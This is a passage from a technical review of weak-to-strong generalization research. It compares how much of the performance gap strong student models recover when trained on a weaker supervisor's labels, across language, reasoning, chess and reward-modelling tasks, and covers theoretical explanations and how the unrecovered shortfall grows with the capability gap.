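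The evidence for the confidence loss was weaker. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, and 16 or more wins would happen by chance only about once in 75 attempts. But the two tests that EleutherAI used also account for the size of each difference, and they gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The confidence loss must therefore have won by smaller margins than it lost by.

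This is consistent with OpenAI's result, which came from a much wider compute gap. EleutherAI assumed that compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes the gap between its two models about 250-fold. In OpenAI's data, the confidence loss also had little effect on pairs with a gap of about that size.

The other changes that EleutherAI tried mostly failed. In one, the trained student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy of the strong model learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. In another, the researchers fitted simple classifiers to the strong model's internal activity and removed the 10 per cent of examples where the classifiers disagreed most with the weak labels. This generally did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training. The researchers suggest that the ordinary method may already bring out nearly all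 of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks.

Lang and colleagues report separate results for SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, which tests common-sense reading of everyday stories. The student was Qwen-14B, and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Plain training | Confidence loss | Reverse KL loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46% | 61% | 48% | 65% |
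| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 6% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 45% | 59% | 50% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 34% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 31% | 45% |

With the same student and the same supervisor, plain training recovered nearly half of the gap on SciQ and almost none of it on BoolQ. This difference is larger than the effect of most methods, so a PGR from one or two datasets is weak evidence about language tasks in general.

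The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases, made no real difference in one, and pushed the student below its supervisor in one. The reverse KL loss improved on plain training in all six, by 2 to 16 points. Ordinary cross-entropy heavily penalizes the student for giving almost no probability to an answer to which the supervisor gives some. Reverse KL penalizes this less, so the student can concentrate its probability on one of the supervisor's possible answers. Lang and colleagues' own selective method scored highest, but its extra correct labels helped.

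### Mathematical reasoning

By 2025, researchers were also applying weak supervision to problems where the student writes out a full solution. The final answer is easy to check, but the training text can contain many steps, any of which may be wrong.

Shi and colleagues compared plain training with their two-stage method on two maths benchmarks and two model families. The results of plain training varied widely. Llama 3 70B, taught by the 8B model, recovered 7 per cent of the gap on GSM8K and 36 per cent on MATH. DeepSeek 67B, taught by a 7B model, recovered 51 and 66 per cent.

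Their first stage, which filters for agreement among the supervisor's ten attempts, accounts for most of the improvement. At the best settings, it raised the four PGRs to 99, 113, 83 and 120 per cent, and the second stage raised them to 121, 121, 90 and 127 per cent. The DeepSeek result on GSM8K is probably the most informative, because the accuracies imply a gap of about 27 points, compared with less than 6 for Llama on the same benchmark.

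This success contrasts with OpenAI's finding that filtering by confidence stopped helping once labels were 70 to 80 per cent correct, a range that includes the Llama supervisor's accuracy on GSM8K. The form of the answers may explain much of the difference. Wrong attempts at a maths problem can produce many different numbers, so agreement among ten attempts is much stronger evidence of correctness than it is on a yes-or-no question, where any two wrong attempts give the same answer.

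The filter was considerably biased towards easy questions. On MATH, where problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5, the strictest setting lowered the average level of the training questions from 3.48 to 2.66. The share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8 to 4.3 per cent. Shi and colleagues found that student performance declined when the filter was too strict, even though the remaining labels were more accurate.

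These PGRs are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Shi and colleagues' supervisors were publicly released chat models that had already been trained to give worked answers, while OpenAI's were pretrained models finetuned only on the benchmark's training questions.

#### Learning from long reasoning

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, studied models that reason at length before answering. The supervisors were small Qwen2.5 models that had learned to do this through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The student was a larger Qwen2.5 model trained on a supervisor's written reasoning, and the ceiling was the same larger model trained with reinforcement learning instead. Their ratio, "reasoning gap recovered", has the same form as PGR, but the student and the ceiling model learned by different methods.

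Their headline figure is a recovery of 94 per cent on MATH, with a 1.5B supervisor and a 7B student. The supervisor scored 59.0, the student 79.0 and the ceiling model 80.2. But the researchers used an answer key to train this student only on reasoning that had led to a correct answer. When the student trained on everything the supervisor wrote, it scored 71.2, a recovery of 58 per cent. The 58 per cent figure is the relevant one when the supervisor can't tell which answers are right.

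Training on unfiltered reasoning from an even weaker supervisor, a 0.5B model that scored 32.2, lowered the 7B student's score from 60.2 to 52.0. The performance gap recovered was still 41 per cent. In the chess experiments, too, a strong model lost ability by imitating a much weaker one while this ratio stayed well above zero.

Yuan and colleagues also trained two larger students under the same 1.5B supervisor. Averaged over five benchmarks, the 14B student recovered 47 per cent of the performance gap without filtering and 71 per cent with it, while the 32B student recovered 50 and 69 per cent. Recovery was roughly constant, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A better supervisor made much more difference for the 32B student, whose unfiltered recovery rose to 81 per cent with a 7B supervisor and 135 per cent with a 14B one.

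#### Learning from the difference between weak models

Some of the newest methods no longer train the student to copy a weak model. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes two models, both smaller than the student, and subtracts the smaller one's predictions from the larger one's. The difference is an estimate of how predictions change as models become more capable, and training pushes the student's predictions in that direction.

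With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B as the two weak models, an 8B student's average accuracy on maths problems rose by 6.0 points to 23.0 per cent. When a 1.7B model replaced the 0.6B one, the gain was 4.7 points. A wider gap between the two weak models therefore helped, but this gap is different from the one between supervisor and student. The gains can't be converted into PGR without a ceiling score.

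*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (September 2026) presents another such method, which uses the change in a weak model during training to adjust how the student learns. Its review of earlier work concludes that weak supervision has succeeded in language understanding, reward modelling and reasoning but "typically recovers only part of the gap".

### Newer reward models

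Open preference data at first sight appear to produce much higher PGRs than OpenAI's private data. Le and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on labels from Llama 3.2 1B, using six public datasets about helpful or harmless replies. Plain training gave PGRs from 32 to 146 per cent.

The difference from OpenAI's results is smaller when measured in points. The Llama students beat their supervisors by 1.0 to 4.9 points, across gaps of only about 2 to 5 points. Both models were also instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already trained them to give replies that people like. This may have made it easier to bring out the distinction between good and bad replies in them than in OpenAI's models, which were only pretrained.

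Results for a second pair of models, Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, show that few conclusions can be drawn from the Llama figures. Plain training gave PGRs from −89 to about 1,000 per cent, and the student did worse than its supervisor on three of the six datasets. The gap to be recovered was below one point on four of the six.

The confidence loss did no better here than on ChatGPT's data. For the Llama pair, it lowered PGR on four of the six datasets and made the student worse than its supervisor on two. Le and colleagues had more success with a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the original pretrained model. It raised PGR on all six Llama datasets, to between 67 and 163 per cent. After plain training, the Llama students also matched or beat their supervisors in all twelve tests on datasets they had not trained on, by up to 5.8 points.

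### The results side by side

The table gives the main PGRs for each task. The last column describes how PGR changes as the student grows under a given supervisor, which can be measured only in experiments with more than one student size. The table includes OpenAI's image experiment, in which the stronger of two students had the lower PGR.

| Task | Supervisor → student | Method | PGR | Trend with student size |
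|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (Burns and colleagues) | Smallest model → GPT-4 | Plain training | About 25% (median) | Rises |
| Same | GPT-2-level → GPT-4 | Plain training | About 50% | Rises |
| Same | Smallest model → GPT-4 | Confidence loss | Nearly 80% (median) | Rises; most help for large students |
| Chess puzzles (Burns and colleagues) | Smallest models → much larger ones | Plain training | Near 0% | Falls |
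| Same | Pairs close in compute | Plain training | Up to more than 40% | Falls |
| Same | Small → large, through two intermediate models | Bootstrapping | Higher than plain training | Accuracy keeps rising |
| ChatGPT preferences (Burns and colleagues) | Various GPT-4-family pairs | Plain training | About 10%, rarely above 20% | Low throughout |
| Same | Various GPT-4-family pairs | Generative fine-tuning | 10 to 20 points higher | No clear trend |
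| Same | Various GPT-4-family pairs | Generative fine-tuning, stopped using correct labels | 30–40% | No clear trend |
| ImageNet photographs (Burns and colleagues) | AlexNet → two DINO networks | Linear probe | 58% and 42% | Lower for the stronger student |
| 21 language datasets (EleutherAI) | Qwen1.5 0.5B → Llama 3 8B | Mostly confidence loss | Above 0% on all 21 | One student size |
| SciQ, BoolQ, CosmosQA (Lang and colleagues) | GPT-2 → Qwen-14B | Plain training | 46%, 4%, 21% | One student size |
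| GSM8K, MATH (Shi and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B → 70B | Plain; two-stage | 7%, 36%; 121%, 121% | One student size |
| Same | DeepSeek 7B → 67B | Plain; two-stage | 51%, 66%; 90%, 127% | One student size |
| Five reasoning benchmarks (Yuan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 1.5B → 14B and 32B | All of the supervisor's reasoning | 47% and 50%, against a reinforcement-learning ceiling | Roughly constant |
| Same | Qwen2.5 1.5B → 14B and 32B | Only reasoning with correct answers | 71% and 69%, against the same ceiling | Roughly constant |
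| Open preference data (Le and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 1B → Llama 3.1 8B | Plain training | 32% to 146% | One student size |
| Same | Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | Plain training | −89% to about 1,000% | One student size |

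## Why a student can outperform its supervisor

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also copy every mistake, so its PGR would be 0, as EleutherAI points out. To score higher, the student has to disagree with the supervisor, mainly where the supervisor is wrong.

On yes-or-no questions, the student's gain is the share of questions on which it corrects the supervisor, minus the share on which it turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the supervisor scores 70 per cent, a student that corrects half of the supervisor's errors gains 15 points. If the student also loses 5 points by rejecting correct answers, it scores 80, which is a PGR of 0.5 when the ceiling is 90.

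### How much students copy

Burns and colleagues measured copying through agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. In the example above, the two agree on 80 per cent of the questions: 65 per cent where both are right and 15 per cent where both are wrong. If agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the student must share some of the supervisor's errors. Under plain training, agreement was high on all three kinds of task and for every model size, and it was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Some shared errors would occur even without copying, because both models find the same questions hard.

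The confidence loss made students agree less often with their supervisors, mostly because they repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a handful of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, meaning that the student matched the true answers more often than it matched its supervisor's answers. On yes-or-no questions, this happens exactly when the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

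The most surprising result is that larger students agreed less with their supervisors than smaller students did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues found this without stopping training early. It is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets, and pessimists about weak supervision expect the opposite trend.

However, less copying doesn't guarantee a higher PGR. Students' overall agreement with their supervisors also fell as student size increased on chess puzzles and reward modelling, where PGR did not rise. A chess student that rejects its supervisor's wrong move can still choose another wrong move, and on any task a student can reject its supervisor's correct answers.

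Copying also develops during training. On the ChatGPT preference data, students close in size to their supervisors usually kept improving. When the student was much larger, its accuracy against the correct answers often rose and then started to fall well before the end of the first epoch (one complete pass through the training data). The student must have been learning general patterns in the supervisor's errors and applying them to new questions. Memorising individual examples can't explain the fall, because the student had not yet seen any example twice.

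Students also overfit to the weak labels on the language tasks, and the confidence loss reduced this overfitting. For pairs with a large gap between student and supervisor, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at peak accuracy instead of peak agreement with the weak labels raised PGR by 15 percentage points under plain training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

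Two sets of labels can contain the same number of errors and still produce very different students. To show this, Burns and colleagues started from correct labels and reversed as many of them as a weak model gets wrong. In one version they chose the labels at random. In others they reversed the labels of the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions on which the ceiling model was least confident, or those it answered correctly with the most confidence. PGR varied greatly between these versions.

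Random errors do the least harm because they follow no pattern. If 30 per cent of labels are wrong at random, most of the labels on any group of similar questions are still right, and the best way to predict the labels is to work out the true answers. Students trained on random errors often kept improving throughout training. If the errors instead fall on the longest questions, a student can reproduce every label with the simple rule of answering long questions incorrectly and all others correctly. Students learned these errors much faster than they learned the errors of a real weak model.

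In a more controlled experiment, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for science questions in SciQ. Each supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could in principle reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000.

Students in this setup barely improved on their supervisors. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' labels with equally accurate ones containing only random errors, the students were far more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the researchers added random errors to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the extra errors, because it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

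This also suggests why one of the researchers' attempted improvements failed. They added random noise to ordinary weak labels, hoping to make the supervisor harder to imitate. Students did imitate it less well, especially early in training, but they did not end up more accurate. The systematic errors were still in the labels after the noise was added.

### Writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt

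Burns and colleagues also tested what happens when the supervisor is trivial to copy. They kept the same questions and strong models, but added a line to every prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict on the question, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked what the student thought. The student could then match its training labels by reading the supervisor's answer off the prompt, without learning which mistakes the supervisor tends to make.

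| Training method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Weak-to-strong generalization almost disappeared. The confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks, consistent with its much wider margin of error, but nearly all of its average advantage was gone.

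The student knew as much about the questions as before, so a high PGR requires both that the student have the relevant knowledge and that the true answer be easier for it to learn than the supervisor's answer. The experiment is deliberately extreme, since no real supervisor's errors are so easy to copy, and it doesn't show how easily superhuman models will imitate people. But it does show that capability alone doesn't ensure that a student will learn the right answers from bad labels.

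### The theory in its simplest form

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) turned this idea into a theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They consider tasks where the answer is a number and measure error as the average squared difference from the correct answer. Pretraining gives the student a fixed set of features, and fine-tuning changes only the weight on each one, so the student can represent any weighted sum of those features.

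With enough weak labels, training finds the representable function that is closest to the supervisor's predictions. Mathematicians call this a projection, and it treats different parts of the supervisor's error differently:

1. The supervisor's prediction is the truth plus an error.
2. The error has two parts. One is a weighted sum of the student's features, so the student can represent it. The other is uncorrelated with all of those features, so the student can't represent any of it.
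3. If the student can represent the truth, the closest function it can find is the truth plus the representable part of the error.
4. The student therefore inherits the representable part in full and drops the rest.

Call the average squares of the two parts R (representable) and U (unrepresentable). The parts are uncorrelated, so the supervisor's squared error is R + U. The student's is R, and the ceiling model's is 0. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, write PGR in terms of such errors, also called risks:

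PGR = (supervisor's risk − student's risk) / (supervisor's risk − ceiling's risk) = U / (R + U)

PGR is then the share of the supervisor's squared error that the student can't represent.

For example, suppose u, z and v are independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct answer is u. The student has the features u and z but not v. Two supervisors each make an error with components of size 1 and 2, so each has a squared error of 1 + 4 = 5.

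| Supervisor's prediction | Student after training | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u + z + 2v | u + z | 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| u + 2z + v | u + 2z | 5 | 4 | 0.2 |

The supervisors are equally accurate, but the first teaches this student much better because most of its error involves v, a feature the student doesn't have. The second supervisor would be the better teacher for a student with v but not z.

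The result changes if the student can't represent the truth exactly. Suppose even the ceiling model has a squared error of 2. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 under the first supervisor and 2 + 4 = 6 under the second, for PGRs of 0.67 and −0.33. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with these same student errors for supervisors with an error of 5. It proves that, in general, the supervisors' errors alone don't determine whether the student will improve on them. That depends on which errors the student can represent.

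#### Misfit

The part of the error that the student drops is also the difference between its predictions and the supervisor's. Charikar and colleagues call the average square of this difference the misfit. In the simple case above, the student's gain equals the misfit. Their theorem covers a wider class of students, whose representable functions only need to form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two functions in the set is also in the set. The gain is then at least as large as the misfit:

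student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. It treats the supervisor as a point outside the set, the truth as a point inside it, and the student as the point in the set nearest to the supervisor. The lines from the student to the other two points meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from student to supervisor and from student to truth.

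Disagreement shows that the student has improved on its supervisor only under the theorem's conditions. A student that gave random answers would also differ greatly from its supervisor. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that the student fit the weak labels as closely as it can and be able to represent the truth. When the student can represent the truth only approximately, or has a limited number of weak labels, extra error terms weaken the guarantee.

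In simulations with small neural networks, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. They also trained a large pretrained chemistry model to predict properties of molecules from the labels of much smaller models. On one dataset, Lipop, subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error correctly identified the most accurate of eight students. But it underestimated all eight students' errors, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of about 1.1 to 1.2.

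The theory fits the earlier experiments well, although they involved classification, which the 2024 theorem does not cover. In the SciQ experiment, the student had all of its supervisor's features, so it could represent the supervisor's entire error, and it gained almost nothing. Random errors are unrelated to any feature, so with enough data the student does not learn them. Writing the weak label into the prompt gives the student a new feature that contains the supervisor's entire error, which makes both U and PGR 0.

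Later work extended the result to classification. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) proves similar inequalities for Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error and the KL divergence between two sets of probabilities. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirements that the student's functions form a convex set and include the truth. Its result is an average over possible training runs, and it includes an extra error term that has to be small for the student to outperform its supervisor. In this analysis, students that make confident predictions also do better, which may help explain why the confidence loss works.

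### Why larger students might copy less

Under the simple theory, giving a student more features can only increase the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. If two students can both represent the truth, the more expressive one therefore copies more of the error and has a lower PGR. A student with all of its supervisor's features would gain nothing. On the language tasks, however, larger students copied fewer errors and had higher PGRs.

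One possible answer is that the theory assumes plentiful data. Burns and colleagues would also expect plain training on unlimited weak labels to end in perfect imitation and a PGR of 0. With a limited number, the student may learn the main pattern in the labels before it has enough examples to learn the supervisor's particular mistakes. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a large study of language models trained on other models' predictions, found that students could outperform smaller teachers, given enough computing power. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi's later review of that study, adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually reduced the advantage towards zero, even when the student was much larger.

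Limited training time can have a similar effect. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analysed two-layer networks, treating wider networks as stronger. For some tasks, when training stopped at the right time, the student's error was proportional to the square of the supervisor's. Reducing the supervisor's error tenfold would then reduce the student's a hundredfold. If the ceiling model made almost no errors, PGR would approach 1 as the supervisor improved. With other stopping times, the improvement was smaller or absent. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes from its error bounds that the strong model should not be trained too much.

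*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows in more detail how training can first correct errors and then restore them. Its images contain easy and hard clues to the right label. In a picture of a dog, the face might be the easy clue and the tail the hard one. The supervisor can use only the easy clues, so it has to guess when a picture shows just a tail. But many training pictures show both, and the supervisor labels these correctly because of the face. The student can learn from these pictures that tails also indicate dogs, and then recognise dogs the supervisor would miss.

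Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student can reach almost perfect accuracy on new pictures while still disagreeing with many of its training labels. When they kept training until the student matched every label, its error rose again to about the supervisor's level. With scarce data, the student can match every training label, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new pictures, provided the dataset isn't too small. It matches the wrong labels by memorising irrelevant details of the mislabelled pictures, and those details rarely recur in new ones.

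Limits on data and training explain why a student doesn't copy everything, but they don't obviously explain why a larger student copies less than a smaller one trained on the same data. Burns and colleagues also saw this trend without early stopping, so a well-chosen stopping time can't be the whole reason.

#### Concepts the student already has

A third answer is salience, meaning how readily a model can use a concept it has learned. Larger pretrained models may represent the true answer so clearly that a few labels are enough to teach the model to use it. A small model's mistakes may have no such representation, so the student would have to learn them from scratch. A larger student would then find the truth easier to learn, but not the errors to the same degree.

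*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical version. In it, a task requires a hard, general skill and an easy, specialised one. The student learned the hard skill in pretraining. The supervisor never learns that skill, but it learns the easy one from fine-tuning. Its imperfect labels are good enough to teach the student the easy skill, and the student then has both. Too much training on these labels can make the student forget the hard skill. This would also fit the cases where chess students ended up worse than before training.

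Burns and colleagues report an experiment that supports this view. Linear probes, which leave the model unchanged, averaged 72 per cent accuracy when trained on correct labels, while fine-tuning on correct labels averaged 82. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78 per cent, noticeably better than the student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the true answers easier for a probe to find in the model, even though the model's output still reflected some of the supervisor's errors. The probe needed correct labels, so this is evidence about the mechanism and not a way to supervise a model without them.

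The benefit of generative fine-tuning on the ChatGPT data also fits this view. But neither experiment tests whether salience causes the trend with model size. A direct test would measure how accessible the true answers and the supervisor's errors are in models of different sizes, and check whether the difference predicts how often the models copy those errors.

#### Larger is not always more expressive

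*Discrepancies are Virtue* measures a model's expressiveness by its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in its features that matter for a task. A strong pretrained model can be less expressive than a weak one by this measure, because its better features let it solve the task with fewer directions. The puzzle may also rest, then, on assuming that a larger model is more expressive. When the student has the lower intrinsic dimension, its errors come from a smaller space, and the less this space overlaps with the supervisor's, the less of the supervisor's error the student inherits.

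When Charikar and colleagues reduced the amount of pretraining data in a simulation, the smaller network learned better features than the larger one, and the two exchanged roles. They concluded that "weak" and "strong" should refer to the quality of a model's features, not its size.

Xu and colleagues propose that a student's size itself helps. They consider all the supervisors that could have led to the same student, such as supervisors trained on different samples of data. A student does well if it predicts the average of these supervisors, because errors that vary between them partly cancel. In one example based on linear regression, they prove that a sufficiently large student approaches this average. However, averaging would not remove errors that all the supervisors share.

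Of these explanations, salience fits the language results most directly, because it accounts for what larger pretrained models have that smaller ones lack. Limits on data and training are probably also necessary, since without them plain training would push any sufficiently expressive student towards matching its supervisor's labels. The proofs cover linear models and small networks, and they show that each mechanism is possible, but not how much each contributes in a large language model.

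### Gains that need no stronger student

Some theories don't require the student to be stronger than its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a linear supervisor and student that use the same features and are trained the same way, without early stopping or a penalty on large weights. The student still outperforms its supervisor when the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range.

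Limiting the number of labels can filter out some of the supervisor's errors. A student with m labels can only learn a solution in m directions, which may be too few to reproduce the supervisor completely. With too few labels, the student misses too much of what the supervisor got right, and with too many it also learns the errors that the supervisor picked up from noise in its own training data. In between, it can keep a larger share of the useful information than of the noise. The range depends on the data, and in some cases the student outperforms the supervisor in two separate ranges.

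Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the student more features than its supervisor. In some conditions, the number of labels still limits what the student learns, and too many labels eliminate its gain over the supervisor. In others, the student's size is the tighter limit, and more labels help.

Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for linear models that learn from one example at a time. This training leaves some random noise in the supervisor's weights, and a student trained on the supervisor's predictions can filter out part of it. Their analysis applies whether the student is stronger than the supervisor or identical to it. Researchers had already observed that in self-distillation, where a network is trained by an identical one, the student can outperform its teacher.

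This makes PGR harder to interpret. If a student recovers 20 per cent of the gap, some of the gain might come from averaging out its supervisor's random errors rather than from knowledge only the stronger model has. Training a second copy of the weak model on the same weak labels would be a useful control. Any improvement by this copy would show how much a student can gain without being more capable than its supervisor.

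### Students that make different mistakes from their supervisors

The theory implies that a supervisor should teach best when its errors differ from those the student tends to make. Goel and colleagues tested a version of this claim on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. They used the confidence loss throughout.

They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reward accuracy, since two very accurate models agree on most questions even if their few errors are unrelated. A basic version, called error consistency, is

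similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If they score 70 and 80 per cent and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent of questions. If they actually agree on 81 per cent, their similarity is (0.81 − 0.62) / 0.38 = 0.5. The researchers' measure, CAPA, refines this by using the models' probabilities and by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

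The more similar the supervisor was to the untrained student, the less the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this relationship reflects differences in accuracy. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but remained statistically significant. Improvement here is measured from the student's own initial accuracy, whereas the gain in PGR is measured from the supervisor's. Goel and colleagues stress that they found only a correlation. Showing that similarity causes smaller gains would require making one model less similar to another without making it less capable.

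To see where the gains came from, the researchers sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model had answered them correctly. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, students were right 71.9 per cent of the time, which is the kind of success that elicitation predicts. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong, students were right 42.2 per cent of the time, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of these successes may instead reflect ordinary variation between training runs, because two copies of the same model trained on different labels won't miss exactly the same questions.

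PGR depends on the choice of ceiling. On average, the untrained students scored 75.1 per cent, the supervisors 79.2, the trained students 82.5 and the usual ceiling models 86.3, for a PGR of about 0.46. Goel and colleagues propose a higher ceiling that also counts the supervisor's knowledge. It is 89.2 per cent, which lowers PGR to 0.33. However, this ceiling is hard to interpret, because on yes-or-no questions even a supervisor that guessed at random would be right on half of the questions the ceiling model gets wrong.

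Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two difficult sets of multiple-choice questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If supervisors and students also become more alike, students will have fewer independent strengths with which to correct their supervisors. But the researchers compared each model with others of about the same ability, so this doesn't show whether a strong student's errors become more or less like those of a much weaker supervisor. In OpenAI's experiments, where the gap between student and supervisor could be very wide, larger students shared fewer of their supervisors' errors.

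## What happens to the shortfall as the capability gap grows

On OpenAI's language tasks, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, and PGR rose. If that trend continued, human supervision might seem safe even for models far more capable than people. But PGR is a share of a gap, and the gap itself grows when the student gets stronger and the supervisor stays the same. The unrecovered part is

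shortfall = (1 − PGR) × (ceiling score − supervisor score)

If the gap doubles and PGR stays the same, the shortfall doubles too.

The shortfall matters because it measures mistakes that better supervision would have prevented. If a model trained to spot dangerous code falls 10 points short of its ceiling, it misjudges about 10 more programs in every hundred than it would after training on correct labels. Those extra mistakes do the same harm whatever share of the gap the training recovered.

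### Rising, flat and falling ratios

The table below uses invented numbers for three students with the same supervisor. The supervisor scores 0 on an open-ended scale of ability, and the students' ceilings are 20, 40 and 80.

| Trend | PGR | Student scores | Shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 30, 70 |
| Flat | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 10, 20, 40 | 10, 20, 40 |
| Rising slowly | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 10, 24, 56 | 10, 16, 24 |
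| Rising quickly | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 | 10, 30, 70 | 10, 10, 10 |

In the first row, stronger students do no better than weaker ones, so all of their extra ability goes unused. OpenAI's results on chess puzzles came close to this with the smallest supervisors. With a flat PGR, students keep improving, but the shortfall grows in proportion to the gap. The shortfall can grow even when PGR rises, as in the third row. PGR rises fast enough to hold the shortfall steady only in the last row.

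PGR is an average over the whole gap, but the change in the shortfall depends on how much the student gains for each point added to the ceiling. If the ceiling rises by one point and the student's score rises by 0.7, the shortfall grows by 0.3, even though a PGR that was 0.5 would increase. The shortfall shrinks only if the student gains more than one point for every point added to the ceiling. When the gap grows k-fold, that requires a new PGR above 1 − (1 − old PGR) / k. If the gap doubles, a PGR of 0.5 has to rise above 0.75, and one of 0.8 above 0.9.

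In some recent results, the shortfall grows while the ratio stays nearly flat. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters to label data for students with 7 and 13 billion. They tested the students on five sets of multiple-choice questions and on chess puzzles. The scores below are for plain training on randomly selected weak labels, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

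| Task | Student size | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 7B | 43.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 0.85 | 4.5 |
| Multiple choice | 13B | 43.1 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 0.83 | 6.5 |
| Chess | 7B | 28.5 | 37.0 | 52.9 | 0.35 | 15.9 |
| Chess | 13B | 28.5 | 38.3 | 54.5 | 0.38 | 16.2 |

Two student sizes can't establish a trend, and the chess differences are small. On the multiple-choice questions, PGR stayed steady even though the supervisor contributed less to the larger student's score. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a different ratio, "recovery", which starts from the student's own score before training. It fell from 48 per cent for the 7B student to 12 per cent for the 13B student. The 13B student scored 73.8 per cent before training. Weak labels added 0.9 points, while correct labels would have added 7.4.

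The gap can also grow because the supervisor gets weaker. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that a 7B model improved more when supervised by another 7B model than by a 1.5B model. This comparison changes the supervisor and keeps the student the same. For human oversight, the relevant case is a fixed supervisor and a stronger student, since people's abilities will stay roughly the same while models improve.

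### The choice of scale can reverse a trend

Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so the gap on a fixed test eventually stops growing, however capable the student becomes. The shortfall in points then levels off too, which can look like success.

Suppose a supervisor scores 60 per cent. One student scores 70 with a ceiling of 80, and a stronger student scores 80 with a ceiling of 98. PGR rises slightly, from 0.50 to 0.53. But the first student makes one and a half times as many mistakes as its ceiling model (30 per cent against 20), while the second makes ten times as many (20 per cent against 2).

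A scale based on odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, reflects this difference. If each score is the logarithm of the odds, PGR in the same example falls from 0.45 to 0.28. Accuracy is suited to counting mistakes on this particular test, and log-odds to measuring how far apart the models are in ability. A claim that PGR rises or falls with student strength is therefore incomplete without the scale.

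### Small steps instead of one large jump

If PGR stays flat while a fixed supervisor directly trains ever stronger students, the shortfall grows without limit. Bootstrapping, in which each model supervises a somewhat stronger one, might prevent this. It beat direct training on OpenAI's chess puzzles. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes a version for human oversight in which people start by aligning a model that is only slightly superhuman.

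Suppose ability is measured on an open-ended scale, and each model's ceiling is d points above the previous model's. The original supervisor performs at its own ceiling, and at every step the student recovers the same share p of the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own ceiling.

1. In the first step the gap is d, so the first student falls (1 − p)d short.
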